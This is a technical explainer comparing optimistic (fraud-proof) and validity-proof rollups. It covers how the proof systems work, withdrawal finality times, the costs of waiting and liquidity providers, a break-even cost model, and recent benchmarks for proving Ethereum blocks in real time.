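Repeating a weak test does not always help. If a protocol catches a cheat half the time and is run 128 times in a row, a cheat survives a live conversation with probability 2^-128. After the Fiat–Shamir transformation, the prover can attack the repetitions one by one. It needs about two tries to get a favorable question in the first, keeps that message, and moves on to the second, so the whole forgery takes only about 256 hashes. Sumcheck does not have this weakness. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) lists it as one of the few interactive proofs that can be made non-interactive without assuming that the hash function is perfectly random. The paper also mentions a published description of Fiat–Shamir that left some values out of the hash, which made the resulting system vulnerable.

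### Proofs, arguments and SNARKs

Cryptographers distinguish a *proof*, which is sound against any prover, from an *argument*, which is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Sumcheck is a proof if the verifier can evaluate the polynomial itself. The bound on a cheating prover's chance of success comes from counting the points where two polynomials agree, so it doesn't depend on the prover's computing power. Adding commitments and Fiat–Shamir turns sumcheck into an argument. Many different tables have the same 32-byte fingerprint, so a prover with unlimited power could commit to one table and open another. This means that false statements can have proofs the verifier would accept, but it isn't feasible to find them.

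Accepting this limit makes short proofs possible for long computations. In 1992, Joe Kilian started from a kind of very long proof that a verifier can check by reading a few random positions. In his system, the prover commits to the long proof with a Merkle tree and reveals only the positions the verifier asks for, each with its Merkle proof. In 1994, Silvio Micali used a hash function to choose the positions, which reduced the exchange to a single short message. Both systems are arguments, as are the validity proofs that rollups use.

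The modern name for such a message is a *SNARK*, a succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. "Succinct" means that the proof is short and, in most uses of the word, quick to check. "Non-interactive" means that the prover sends one message and answers no questions. "Of knowledge" means that a prover who can produce a convincing proof must have a witness. Rollups depend on this last property because a hash function maps countless inputs to each output. Some set of data with almost any given state root therefore probably exists, and a proof of its existence would be useless. The operator has to show that it knows an old state with the stored root and that the batch turns that state into one with the new root.

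### Pairing-based and hash-based systems

Proof systems differ most in how they commit to polynomials. *Pairing-based* systems hide numbers inside points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can add the hidden numbers, and can check a single multiplication of them with an operation called a pairing.

In KZG, the best-known pairing-based commitment, somebody picks a secret number *s* and publishes *s*, *s*², *s*³ and so on in hidden form. The prover combines these into a hidden *f*(*s*), a single curve point that serves as the commitment. If *f*(*z*) = *y*, then *f*(*X*) − *y* is divisible by *X* − *z*. To show that *f*(*z*) = *y*, the prover sends the quotient *q*, evaluated at *s* and hidden in another curve point. The verifier then uses a pairing to check that *f*(*s*) − *y* = (*s* − *z*) × *q*(*s*). This again checks a polynomial equation at one random point, *s*, which nobody is supposed to know.

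Anyone who knew *s* could pick a false *y*, divide *f*(*s*) − *y* by *s* − *z*, and pass the check. The people who create *s* must therefore destroy it, in a procedure called a *trusted setup*. Projects usually share the task among many participants, so that the secret is safe if at least one deletes their part. Groth16, a widely used pairing-based system, needs a new setup for every set of equations, while Plonk, another such system, needs a single setup for all sets up to a certain size.

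*Hash-based* systems need no secret. The prover evaluates the polynomial at several times as many points as the table has entries and builds a Merkle tree over this longer list. The verifier must check that the list comes from a polynomial of low degree. In the most common test, FRI, the prover repeatedly uses a random number to fold the list to half its length, until only a trivial polynomial is left. The verifier checks at random positions that each list follows from the one before. A longer starting list allows fewer checks and a shorter proof but takes more work to produce. According to a16z crypto, a list 16 times as long as the table can make the proof a quarter of the size it would be with a list twice as long as the table, but the prover takes eight times as long.

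| | Pairing-based | Hash-based |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a proof | 256 bytes for Groth16 on the curve BN254 | Usually hundreds of kilobytes |
| Trusted setup | Needed | Not needed |
| Security rests on | Hard problems about elliptic curves | Hash functions |
| Large quantum computer | Could forge proofs | No efficient attack known |

In a16z crypto's example of a polynomial of degree 2^20 at 128-bit security, a straightforward hash-based proof using FRI takes up nearly 500 KiB, and the usual optimisations don't bring it below 200 KiB. StarkWare, a company that builds validity rollups, popularised the name STARK for its hash-based proofs. STARKs are non-interactive in practice, so they are also SNARKs.

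Xia and colleagues call hash-based systems "plausibly post-quantum". Elliptic curves can also fail sooner than expected. CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026) reported on 6 December that Ethereum Foundation researchers had warned people to treat BN254 as insecure even against ordinary computers.

### Combining proofs by recursion

Checking a proof is a computation, so a prover can also prove that it checked a proof correctly. This technique, called *recursion*, lets a prover handle a run too long to prove in one piece. The prover cuts the run into segments and proves, for each segment, that the program leads from one state hash to the next. Different machines can work on different segments at the same time.

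The prover then merges neighbouring proofs. If one proof covers the run from state hash *a* to state hash *b*, and another covers the run from *b* to *c*, a small program can check both proofs and confirm that the first run ends where the second begins. A proof that this program ran correctly covers the run from *a* to *c* and need not be longer than either of the two proofs it replaces. A run of 2^40 steps, cut into segments of 2^20 steps, gives 1,048,576 proofs, which twenty rounds of merging reduce to one.

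Every merge requires writing the verifier's work as equations, including the hashes it computes. Ordinary hash functions shuffle bits in ways that need many equations, so designers have invented hash functions that need few, such as Poseidon2.

Recursion also lets a prover use a hash-based system for the long computation and then make a small pairing-based proof that the large hash-based proof passes verification. At the 16 gas a byte that Buterin used in 2021, putting a 500 KiB proof on Ethereum would take about eight million gas, while a 256-byte proof would take only about 4,000. Because the large proof stays off the chain, the prover can also choose settings that make it bigger but faster to produce. However, the contract checks only the pairing-based proof, so an attacker who can forge one does not need to break the hash-based system. The combination therefore loses the hash-based system's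 resistance to quantum computers.

### Proving ordinary programs with a zkVM

Early users of SNARKs wrote a separate set of equations for each program, often by hand. This can give very efficient proofs, but it takes specialist skill, and every change to the program requires new equations. A *zkVM* is a virtual machine that lets people prove a run of any program compiled for it. Its designers write one set of equations for the instructions of a simple processor, most often RISC-V, and the program becomes part of the input. Optimism's Cannon takes the same approach to fraud proofs.

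A developer writes a program in an ordinary language such as Rust and compiles it. The zkVM runs the program and records the registers and memory accesses at every step. The zkVM's equations require each row of this record to follow from the one before, according to the instruction being run. For operations that are awkward to write as equations, the prover can instead show that each combination of inputs and output appears in a fixed table. For example, a table of the exclusive-or of every pair of bytes has 65,536 rows. Such tables are also useful for neural networks.

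Memory needs a separate check, because a program may read a value it wrote millions of steps earlier. Merkle proofs are practical for the one disputed step of a fraud proof, but proving a Merkle path for every memory access in the run would take far more computation. Many zkVMs instead have the prover make a second copy of the list of accesses, sorted by address and then by time. In the sorted list, every read comes right after the write or read whose value it should match, so simple equations between neighbouring entries are enough to check the values.

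The prover must also show that the two lists contain the same entries. It treats each entry as a number *a*, picks up a random *t*, and multiplies together the terms (*t* − *a*) for each list. The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so two lists with the same entries give the same product. Lists with different entries give different polynomials in *t*, which agree at no more points than there are entries.

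The zkVM divides a long record into segments, proves each one, and merges the proofs. The verifier receives a short proof, a fingerprint of the program, and the public inputs and outputs. On a rollup, these include the old state root, the batch and the new state root. StarkWare notes that users' signatures can stay off the base chain, because the proof also shows that the operator checked them. The contract's work barely depends on how many transactions the batch contains.

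A zkVM lets a developer prove that software ran correctly even if the people who wrote it know nothing about proof systems, and the zkVM's designers have to get the equations right only once for each instruction. But the prover has to prove all the work of a general-purpose processor, such as fetching and decoding instructions, which equations written for one program would avoid. The proof also covers the program exactly as compiled, including any mistakes in its libraries. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes a flaw in a library for the zkVM OpenVM that let a prover pass off false results even though the proving system was sound.

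### Short proofs that hide nothing

A *zero-knowledge* proof, the kind that zkVMs and ZK rollups are named after, reveals nothing except that the statement is true. A proof can have this property without being succinct, and a succinct proof can still leak information about the witness.

In the sumcheck example, the prover's messages reveal information about the table. When the prover sends 3 + 2*x*, the verifier can set *x* = 0 and learn that the first two values add up to 3. If those values were someone's bank balances, this would be a breach of privacy. To prevent the leak, the prover can add a random polynomial to the one it is proving, which makes its messages look random. It must commit to the random polynomial in advance so that it cannot use it to cheat. Thaler therefore treats zero knowledge as an addition to a proof system that already works without it.

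Most ZK rollups leave out the zero-knowledge property. They usually publish enough data for anyone to reconstruct the accounts, and use the proof only to reduce the base chain's work. According to a16z crypto, the loose use of "ZK" may go back to Zcash, the first large-scale deployment of SNARKs, whose proofs were in fact zero-knowledge. Thaler prefers the term "validity rollup", and warns that a developer who sees "ZK" in the name of a software library may use the library to protect secrets that it doesn't hide.

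Some applications need both properties. A mixing pool is a service that breaks the link between deposits and withdrawals, so a user who withdraws has to prove that one of the deposits was theirs without revealing which. A company also needs a zero-knowledge proof if it wants to prove that it ran a particular AI model while keeping the model's weights secret.

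## How long each design takes to make a result final

A payment between two users of OP Mainnet, an optimistic rollup, is final after about 15 to 30 minutes, but withdrawing the money to Ethereum then takes a week. The withdrawal takes longer because it depends on a contract that doesn't re-run the rollup's transactions, while a computer that re-runs them can settle what happened much sooner. According to Optimism's *transaction finality*, people often mistakenly think the week-long withdrawal means that every transaction on the rollup needs seven days.

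### Two kinds of finality

Anyone who runs a rollup node computes the state by running the batches. For a given order of transactions, they can be sure of the result immediately in both designs, without waiting for a challenge window to end or a validity proof to arrive.

The node still has to wait for the order of transactions to become irreversible. OP Mainnet's operator puts a transaction into a block within about two seconds and posts the batch to Ethereum a few minutes later. Ethereum normally takes another 13 to 19 minutes to finalise the block that contains the batch. The rollup Base has similar stages. Its *Transaction Finality* gives about 200 milliseconds for the rollup block, two minutes for the batch to reach Ethereum, and 20 minutes for Ethereum to finalise it.

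Only the contract has to wait for the challenge window or a proof. Rollup nodes ignore a false state root, and a successful challenge removes it without changing any transactions on the rollup. The long wait therefore affects only people who need the contract to do something, usually to release money it holds on Ethereum.

### Fraud proofs: about a week

Arbitrum's *Monitor withdrawals programmatically* describes the stages of a withdrawal from Arbitrum One and how long they take. The operator posts the batch within minutes. Somebody then has to post a claim about the resulting state, which can take up to an hour. The challenge window lasts 45,818 Ethereum blocks, or about 6.4 days. After that, the contract pays only when someone sends a transaction to collect the money. Arbitrum tells users to expect about seven days in all.

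The seven-day window accounts for almost all of this time. L2BEAT's *Finality page* gives the example of an OP Mainnet withdrawal from April 2025 that became available after 7 days, 58 minutes and 12 seconds.

A dispute makes the wait longer. L2BEAT's *Arbitrum One* gives a maximum of 12 days and 17 hours if both sides move as slowly as the rules allow. A grace period of about 48 hours follows, so that a committee called the Security Council can intervene if the contract that runs the disputed step has a bug. Delays also add up when one rollup is built on another. Money leaving a chain that settles on Arbitrum One must pass through two windows in turn, which takes roughly two weeks even without a dispute.

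The window has to be this long because a challenger may be unable to get any transaction onto Ethereum for days. L2BEAT's *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks* considers an attacker who controls a majority of Ethereum's validators, the computers that vote on which blocks to accept. This attacker could post a false state root, block every challenge until the window closed, and take the rollup's money, even though it could not take coins from an ordinary Ethereum account without the owner's signature. To stop the attack, other users would have to change Ethereum's software and expel the attacking validators. L2BEAT allows one day to notice the censorship, five to agree on the change and put it into effect, and one for the challenger to complete the dispute.

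Cutting the number of rounds in a dispute would therefore save little time, since only one of the seven days is allotted to them. An attacker could also spread the censorship out. If the honest side has to make 35 moves on a seven-day clock, delaying each by about five hours is enough to use up the seven days.

If censorship were less coordinated, that would justify a much shorter window. Donno supposes that each block has an independent 99% chance of leaving out the challenge and that an attacker could steal a million ether with a false root. The chance that all 1,800 blocks in a six-hour window leave out the challenge is 0.99^1800, so the attacker can expect to steal only about 0.014 ether. This calculation fails against a controlling majority, which can exclude the challenge from every block.

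L2BEAT, which rates rollups by maturity, has since accepted shorter windows for those at Stage 1, where a committee can still replace a rollup's contracts without notice. Its *Stage 1 update* argues that users of such a rollup already accept a bigger risk than a majority attack on Ethereum, and lowers the minimum window from seven days to five. One of the five days allows for an attacker who bribes block producers to leave out challenges. Even against $100 billion in bribes, a challenger who offered a tip of about $14 million could expect to get a transaction through within a day. The other four days allow for network failures. Base has cut its window to five days, or one day when two different kinds of proof support the same claim.

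### Validity proofs: usually a few hours

On a validity rollup, the contract must wait for the operator to fill a batch, the prover to prove it and Ethereum to verify the proof. On ZKsync's chains, filling a batch takes a few minutes and proving it takes about an hour. ZKsync also adds a safety delay, so money is available after about three hours at the earliest.

ZKsync's *Withdrawal delay* explains that withdrawals are delayed to guard against a bug in the equations behind the proofs. An attacker who found such a bug and also broke into the operator's servers could get the contract to accept a false state. The delay gives ZKsync's team time to notice an unusual outflow and have the system frozen. It was originally 21 hours and is now at least three. It starts when the operator commits the batch to Ethereum, so the prover can work during the delay. Busy chains may need another one or two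 hours because the operator settles several batches together to save money.

Starknet handles the same risk without a standing delay. According to Starknet's *StarkGate*, withdrawals become available after the next proven state update on Ethereum. If a serious flaw turns up, a security agent can limit withdrawals of an affected token to 5% of the locked value per day. At that rate, paying everyone out would take at least 20 days.

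Operators also wait to save money on verification. Provers can now prove an Ethereum block in seconds, but the contract does nearly the same work to check a proof for a small batch as for a large one. Buterin allowed 500,000 gas for checking a proof. At that rate, sending a proof every ten minutes would use 72 million gas a day, while sending one every two hours would use six million. Rollups with little traffic have few users to share this cost, so they tend to wait longer. In 2023, Donno found that Starknet sent a proof only every ten hours and planned to shorten the interval as traffic grew.

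Linea, another validity rollup, has shortened its wait in this way. In June 2025, L2BEAT recorded an average of five hours between its proofs. Linea's *Fast finality* reports a median time to finality of less than 1 hour and 40 minutes in December 2025, including the time Ethereum needs to finalise the block with the proof. Linea's *Transaction finality*, from mid-2026, gives a median of about two hours and a limit of 16 hours in normal operation. Faster provers made it possible to send proofs continuously instead of in infrequent large batches, and Linea planned to bring the time to finality below 30 minutes by doing so.

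### The price of waiting

Someone who waits *T* days for *V* dollars, and could have earned a yearly return *r* on them, loses

*V* × *r* × *T* / 365.

For $1 million at 5% a year, the waits described above cost:

| Wait | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Arbitrum One, OP Mainnet | $959 |
| 5 days | Base, normal window | $685 |
| 1 day | Base, short window | $137 |
| 3 hours | ZKsync, minimum | $17 |
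| 2 hours | Linea, median | $11 |

A person withdrawing $1,000 from OP Mainnet loses about 96 cents, which may be less than the transaction fees. The formula leaves out problems that can matter more. A token's price may fall before its owner can sell it on Ethereum, and someone who has to make a payment today can't use money that arrives next week.

### Paying for a faster withdrawal

Users can avoid the wait by going to a *liquidity provider*, a business that pays them on Ethereum from its own funds and takes over their money on the rollup. In the version StarkWare describes, the user signs a conditional payment to the provider on the rollup, and the provider pays the same amount from an Ethereum contract that StarkWare calls a "cookie jar". The provider later refills the jar with an ordinary withdrawal. It can safely pay within minutes because it can run a rollup node to check that the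 user has the money.

The provider now waits instead of the user, and charges a fee for doing so. If capital costs 5% a year, the fee must be at least 0.096% to cover a seven-day window, before gas, risk and profit. In *Faster Withdrawals*, Base gives this as its reason for moving to a five-day window, and expects lower fees for users because providers get their capital back sooner. At the same rate, the change saves a provider $274 per million dollars.

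A provider also needs enough capital to keep paying while it waits. If its customers withdraw $10 million a day through a seven-day window, it has $70 million tied up at any time. With a two-hour wait, the figure is about $830,000. Arbitrum warns that providers have a limited supply of each asset, so a very large withdrawal may have to wait the full window.

The service works only for interchangeable assets. A provider can hand over a million dollars on Ethereum in exchange for a million on the rollup, but it can't do this with a unique digital collectible because there is no second copy. StarkWare mentions a similar problem with shielded tokens, whose owners would have to reveal to the provider which token they were moving.

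A provider also cannot speed up an instruction sent from the rollup to Ethereum. Arbitrum's token holders vote on the rollup, and their decisions reach the contracts on Ethereum by the same route as withdrawals. An ordinary upgrade waits 8 days on the rollup, then 6 days and 8 hours for the challenge window, then 3 more days on Ethereum. A provider's money cannot shorten the wait, because the contracts on Ethereum need confirmation that the vote took place.

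Some chains built with Arbitrum's software offer a different kind of "fast withdrawal", in which the contract itself accepts a claim after as little as 15 minutes if every member of a committee approves it. This also works for collectibles and instructions, but users have to trust the committee because the contract no longer waits for outside challengers.

### Are validity proofs a thousand times more capital-efficient?

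StarkWare originally claimed that validity proofs were 1,000 times more capital-efficient for withdrawals than fraud proofs. It divided the week a fraud proof needs by the ten minutes it expected a validity proof to need, which gives 1,008. The cost of waiting is proportional to the waiting time *T*, so it falls by the same factor, from $959 to 95 cents on a million dollars.

The calculation is correct, but neither ZKsync nor Linea lets users withdraw in ten minutes. A seven-day wait is 84 times as long as Linea's two hours and 56 times as long as ZKsync's three. Base's five-day wait is 60 times as long as Linea's and 40 times as long as ZKsync's. In 2023, Donno reported a ten-hour gap between proofs on StarkWare's Starknet, which made a seven-day wait about 17 times as long. A later version of StarkWare's post reduced the claim to "100x or greater", which is still more than ZKsync or Linea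 achieves. If Linea reached 30 minutes, a seven-day wait would be 336 times as long.

StarkWare also argued that the ratio stays the same whatever method a provider uses to decide how much to keep in reserve, including planning for peak demand. This is true only if withdrawals arrive evenly. Suppose customers withdraw $70 million a week. A provider that can refill its reserve once a week needs $70 million, and one that can refill every ten minutes needs about $69,000 on average. But if a single customer withdraws $2 million at once, the second provider needs $2 million in reserve no matter how fast it can refill, and the ratio drops from about 1,000 to 35.

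Replacing a seven-day wait with a two-hour one saves only $947 on a million dollars, less than a tenth of a percent. Owners who keep their money on the rollup save nothing, because they can use it there the whole time. The shorter wait is worth much more to a provider that moves the same capital back and forth every day than to a user who withdraws once a year.

### Actions that cannot be undone

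A challenge window protects a rollup's money because the contract holds the money until the window closes. If someone on Base starts a withdrawal based on a false claim and a challenger defeats that claim, the withdrawal can't go through. An honest user whose withdrawal relied on the same claim has to prove it again from a correct one, and loses only time.

If the contract paid out immediately and a challenger proved the fraud three days later, the thief would already have the money. The contract could seize the deposit backing the false claim, but this would cover the damage only if the deposit were at least as large. On Arbitrum One the deposit is 3,600 ether, far less than the $2.98 billion that its bridge held in July 2026.

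Optimistic checking is therefore suitable only if users can delay irreversible actions or recover their losses afterwards. A bank transfer can often wait. But if a company publishes a confidential document because a program wrongly classified it as harmless, or an AI agent deletes the only copy of a file because of a model's false output, a later challenge can't undo the harm. The threat of losing a deposit may still discourage cheating in such cases.

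With a validity proof, the user can check the result before acting, provided the action can wait for the proof. A car's braking system can't wait even a few seconds. For decisions that fast, the user has to trust the prover or run the computation on their own machine.

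## What each design costs to run

The two designs differ in the costs of withdrawal delays, watchers, disputes and proofs. A single formula can combine these costs to give the price above which a proof is no longer worthwhile.

### The cost model

Let *c* be the cost of running the computation once. The model has six other terms:

| Term | Meaning | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| *w* | Number of watchers who re-run the computation | Each watcher pays *c* |
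| *d* | Chance of a dispute | |
| *D* | Cost of a dispute | The two sides, partly from the loser's deposit |
| *L* | Cost of the extra delay | Users who withdraw, or liquidity providers |
| *a* | Proving overhead | The operator pays *ac* |
| *v* | Cost of checking the proof | The operator |

In the optimistic design, the prover and every watcher run the computation once, so the total is

(1 + *w*)*c* + *dD* + *L*.

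In the validity design, the prover runs the computation, proves it and pays for the check, so the total is

(1 + *a*)*c* + *v*.

Both kinds of rollup also pay to publish their transaction data on Ethereum, which the model leaves out because it appears on both sides. Setting the two totals equal, subtracting *c* from each and dividing by *c* gives the *break-even overhead*:

*a*\* = *w* + (*dD* + *L* − *v*)/*c*.

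If the real overhead is below *a*\*, validity proofs take less total computation. Ten watchers do as much computation as it takes to generate a proof with an overhead of ten. A watcher who re-runs only a random tenth of the computations counts as a tenth of a watcher.

Take a rollup that posts one claim an hour. Running the hour's transactions costs $1, and ten watchers re-run them. During that hour, users start to withdraw $100,000. They wait seven days for it, which costs them $96 at 5% a year. There is a one in 10,000 chance of a dispute that would cost $20,000, which adds $2. Checking a proof would cost $1. Then

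*a*\* = 10 + (2 + 96 − 1)/1 = 107.

The optimistic total is $109. The validity total would be $52 with an overhead of 50, and $302 with an overhead of 300.

A dispute on Arbitrum One might cost the honest side roughly the $20,000 given above. This estimate and the examples below assume that a unit of gas costs one gwei (a billionth of an ether) and an ether costs $3,000. At those prices, the 30 million gas that an honest party may need in a BoLD challenge costs only $90, but locking up a deposit of 3,600 ether for the maximum of 12 days and 17 hours costs about $18,800 at 5% a year.

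### Who pays

In this example, the operator of the optimistic rollup pays only $1 of the $109 total. Users lose $96 by waiting, and the watchers spend $10. With validity proofs and a proving overhead of 50, the total falls to $52, but the operator pays all of it. An operator that considers only its own costs will therefore keep the optimistic design long after validity proofs become cheaper overall. It has a reason to switch only if it can charge users for faster withdrawals or fears losing them to a rival.

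Some watchers, such as liquidity providers and exchanges that have to know whether a customer's deposit arrived, need to run a rollup node anyway, so checking the operator's claims costs them little extra. A volunteer pays the full cost of running a node and normally earns nothing, because a watcher can win a deposit only when somebody posts a false claim.

Provers can be unpaid too. EIP-8025 is a proposal to let Ethereum nodes check blocks by verifying proofs instead of re-running the blocks. Von Daniels writes that the provers would work for free during the proposal's optional first phase.

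### Checking a proof on Ethereum

Succinct, which develops the zkVM SP1, says checking an SP1 proof on Ethereum costs about 270,000 gas with Groth16 and 300,000 with Plonk. Checking an OpenVM proof costs 316,000 gas, or 95 cents at the prices above. According to Horizen Labs, most of the gas for a Groth16 proof pays for pairings, whose cost is fixed, and each public input adds a smaller charge. Ethereum charges 181,000 gas for the four pairings.

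An operator can spread this fixed cost over many transactions. Habib (2025), in *Analyzing Performance Bottlenecks in Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Rollups on Ethereum*, reproduces 2024 measurements of two rollups. ZKsync Era used 458,527 gas to verify a batch, which is 118 gas per transaction for its median batch of 3,895 transactions and 945 for its smallest batch of 485. Polygon zkEVM had a median batch of 27 transactions, so it verified about 20 batches at a time for 378,461 gas, or roughly 700 gas per transaction. All three figures are a small fraction of the 21,000 gas that a plain transfer uses on Ethereum.

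Ahmadvand and Souto (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective ZK-Rollups*, modelled how a rollup should weigh these savings against the longer wait for a large batch. Their rollup merges its proofs in stages and pays Ethereum to verify only the last one. They used a constraint solver to find the cheapest set of machines and batch sizes for a given traffic level and time to finality, and found possible savings of up to 70%. They had to limit the time to finality because the cheapest arrangement for a rollup with little traffic could otherwise take several days to finalise a transaction, which would give up most of the advantage over fraud proofs.

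Among validity rollups, Scroll reportedly paid Ethereum $21.29 million over a year, ZKsync $16.69 million and Linea $12.01 million. These sums include the cost of publishing data, which an optimistic rollup would also have to pay, but not the cost of running the provers.

### Proving an Ethereum block

The best public measurements of proving costs come from Ethereum's blocks. A new block appears every 12 seconds, and *real-time proving* means finishing the proof of one block before the next arrives. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) also asks that proofs stay under 300 KiB, avoid trusted setups, and have 128 bits of security, or at least 100 bits in the first months. Ethproofs (2025), a Foundation team that tracks provers, adds that the hardware should cost no more than $100,000 and draw no more than 10 kilowatts.

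Provers now need far less hardware than they used to. *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs* (Sun, 2026) reports results for OpenVM 2.1 Preview on 7,200 Ethereum blocks. Four Nvidia RTX 5090s, which are consumer graphics cards, took an average of 5.0 seconds to prove a block and finished 99% of blocks within 9.7 seconds. Axiom, the company that produced these figures, does not yet recommend this version for production.

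*Faster Real-Time Proving with OpenVM 2.0 Beta* (Sun, April 2026) put the cost of proving a block at one cent, for an average of 4.4 seconds on 16 cards, or about 51 cents per card per hour. At that rate, five seconds on four cards costs 0.28 cents, and renting the four cards all year costs about $18,000.

Proving a block faster costs more. The July version takes 2.4 seconds a block with 16 cards, instead of 5.0 with fewer cards, but it uses 38 card-seconds instead of 20. An operator that can wait 5.0 seconds can therefore prove the same block for about half the price.

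In a trial on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network, provers are keeping up with a live chain. According to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* (2026), an Ethereum Foundation engineer is running OpenVM on 16 RTX 5090 GPUs. Eight prove runs of ethrex and eight prove runs of reth, two programs that execute Ethereum blocks. By 26 October, the trial had produced more than 36,000 proofs, each in six to seven seconds. The engineer advised validators to keep executing blocks themselves and not to base their votes on the proofs yet.

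### How fast the cost has fallen

In 2024, Succinct's *Upgrade any OP Stack chain to use ZKPs in just 1 hour* estimated that proving a transaction on an optimistic rollup would cost 0.5 to 1 cent. At one cent per Ethereum block and about 200 transactions a block, proving would cost 0.005 cents per transaction, at least a hundred times less than the 2024 estimate.

The amount of hardware has fallen just as quickly. The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM 'SP1 Hypercube,' claims real-time Ethereum proving* covered the first system to come close to real time, and FXStreet's *Pico Prism proves 99.6% of ETH blocks in real time* (2025) covered a rival that needed a third as many cards. Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs* and Sun (2026), in *Proving Ethereum in Real Time with OpenVM 2.0*, brought the number down to 16. All but the last row of this table are now history:

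| Date | System | Graphics cards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | SP1 Hypercube | 200 RTX 4090 | 93% of blocks in real time |
| September 2025 | Pico Prism | 64 RTX 5090 | 99.6% in real time |
| Later in 2025 | SP1 Hypercube | 16 RTX 5090 | 99.7% within 12 seconds |
| January 2026 | OpenVM 2.0 | 16 RTX 5090 | 99% within 11.8 seconds |
| April 2026 | OpenVM 2.0 Beta | 10 RTX 5090 | 99% within 10.0 seconds |
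| July 2026 | OpenVM 2.1 Preview | 4 RTX 5090 | 99% within 9.7 seconds |

The May 2025 system took 10.3 seconds per block on average, or 2,060 card-seconds. The July 2026 system takes 20 card-seconds per block, about a hundredth as many, though its cards are also faster.

Estimates of the fall in price vary more. Ethproofs reported a drop from $1.69 to under a cent per proof during 2025, but the same review says costs fell by a factor of 15. *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025) gives a factor of 45. It also warns that many systems measured in 2025 relied on unproven mathematical conjectures, some of which researchers have since disproved, so a system advertised with 100 bits of security might have only 80. The 2026 figures for OpenVM are for 100 bits of provable security. The Foundation wanted 128 by the end of the year, and extra security usually means a larger proof.

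### The overhead in practice

Calculating *a* also requires the cost of running a block without proving it. LambdaClass, which develops ethrex, expects Ethereum's next upgrade to double ethrex's speed to two billion gas a second, so ethrex presumably runs at about one billion now. At that speed, a full block of 60 million gas takes 0.06 seconds to run, compared with 20 card-seconds to prove. If a server costs as much per hour as a graphics card, the overhead is about 330. Ethereum adjusts its fees to keep blocks half full on average, and the overhead for such a block would be nearer 670.

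Proving a computation can take several hundred times as much work as running it and still save work overall, if enough computers would otherwise repeat the computation. Suppose 5,000 Ethereum nodes each take 0.06 seconds to run a block, for a total of 300 seconds. Hagopian (2025), in *Benchmarking zkVMs for Ethereum*, says that checking a proof takes a couple of milliseconds. One proof and 5,000 checks would take about 30 seconds of machine time. The saving grows with block size, because checking a proof takes about as long for a block of 600 million gas as for one of 60 million.

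A rollup has far fewer watchers, but each has to keep a server on all the time, even if it works for only 0.06 seconds out of every 12. At 51 cents an hour each, ten such servers cost $5.11 an hour. For a rollup with as much traffic as Ethereum, the four graphics cards needed for validity proofs would cost $2.05 an hour, and checking one proof an hour would add 95 cents, for a total of $3.00. On these figures, validity proofs are cheaper even if nobody ever withdraws money. The comparison leaves out the cost of merging 300 block proofs into one and the salaries of the people who maintain either system.

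### Where the overhead comes from

A processor that adds two numbers can discard them once it has the sum, but a prover has to keep the whole row of values that records the step and commit to it. If a row has 50 entries and a hash-based system doubles the length of the table, the prover has to compute and hash 100 numbers for a single addition, before it even proves that the row is correct. The cost of a proof therefore rises with the number of processor cycles in the run, as *Unaligned Incentives* (2025) explains.

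Committing to these values can take more time than everything else combined. *Correctable Enrollment and One-Transaction Seed Proofs for Ethereum's Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) measured a hash-based prover on three machines and found that Merkle commitments took 49 to 66% of the time for each step without a graphics card. In pairing-based systems, the prover commits by multiplying many elliptic-curve points, each by a different number, and adding up the results. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) puts this at over 70% of computing time on ordinary processors.

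Hardware that speeds up one part of proving speeds up the whole process by less. Custom chips have made the elliptic-curve sums as much as 77.7 times faster, but complete proofs only about five times faster. In the hash-based system, a graphics card made the commitments 1.9 to 8.4 times faster and a whole step 1.3 to 2.5 times faster.

Field arithmetic also makes some operations that run fast on a processor slow to prove. Ordinary hash functions are among the worst because they need many equations. Hagopian gives the example of BLAKE2f, a hashing operation built into Ethereum, which takes about ten times as much work, relative to other operations, inside a zkVM as outside it. Designers add special circuits, called precompiles, for the most common of these operations. According to *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance* (2025), the zkVMs RISC Zero and SP1 also have no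 floating-point instructions, so a program has to replace each one with many integer instructions. Verma, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *ZKProphet* that proof arithmetic runs only on the 32-bit integer units of the prover's graphics card, leaving its floating-point units idle.

Memory use adds to both the proving time and the hardware needed. The emulated machine inside a zkVM has none of the caches that make a real processor fast. On RISC Zero, reading a word from a page that is already loaded takes one cycle, but loading a new page takes about 1,130. The prover also has to store the very large table it is working on. Habib's computer, with 32 GB of memory, crashed during the trusted setup when he raised the size to 2^20, and he notes that Polygon zkEVM's prover needed about a terabyte. *Performance Bottlenecks in Computing ZK Proofs on a GPU* (2026) describes a GPU prover that spent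 so much time managing memory that a well-configured CPU could be faster.

An average can hide operations with very high overhead. Von Daniels warns that an attacker could craft a block that takes minutes to prove. On a rollup, if an operation's gas price doesn't reflect its proving cost, an attacker can also pay a small fee and leave the operator with a large bill. *Unaligned Incentives* calls this a "prover killer" attack. Developers can respond by raising the gas price of such operations or removing them. EIP-8200, a proposal for Ethereum, would replace some rarely used built-in functions with ordinary contract code that is easier to prove.

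### When the computation itself is expensive

A cheaper proof doesn't change the break-even overhead, but it does let proofs compete on larger computations. When *a* is greater than *w*, proofs are cheaper in total for any computation that costs less than

*c*\* = (*dD* + *L* − *v*)/(*a* − *w*).

In the example of the hourly claim, the numerator is $97 and there are ten watchers:

| Proving overhead | Proofs are cheaper if the computation costs less than |
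|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0.10 |
| 300 | $0.33 |
| 100 | $1.08 |
| 30 | $4.85 |
| 15 | $19.40 |
| 10 or less | Any amount |

Rollups are at the favourable end of this table. An hour of full Ethereum blocks takes about 18 seconds to run, which costs a quarter of a cent at 51 cents an hour. Even a proof that took 1,000 times as much computation would cost less than $3, compared with the $96 that users lose by waiting.

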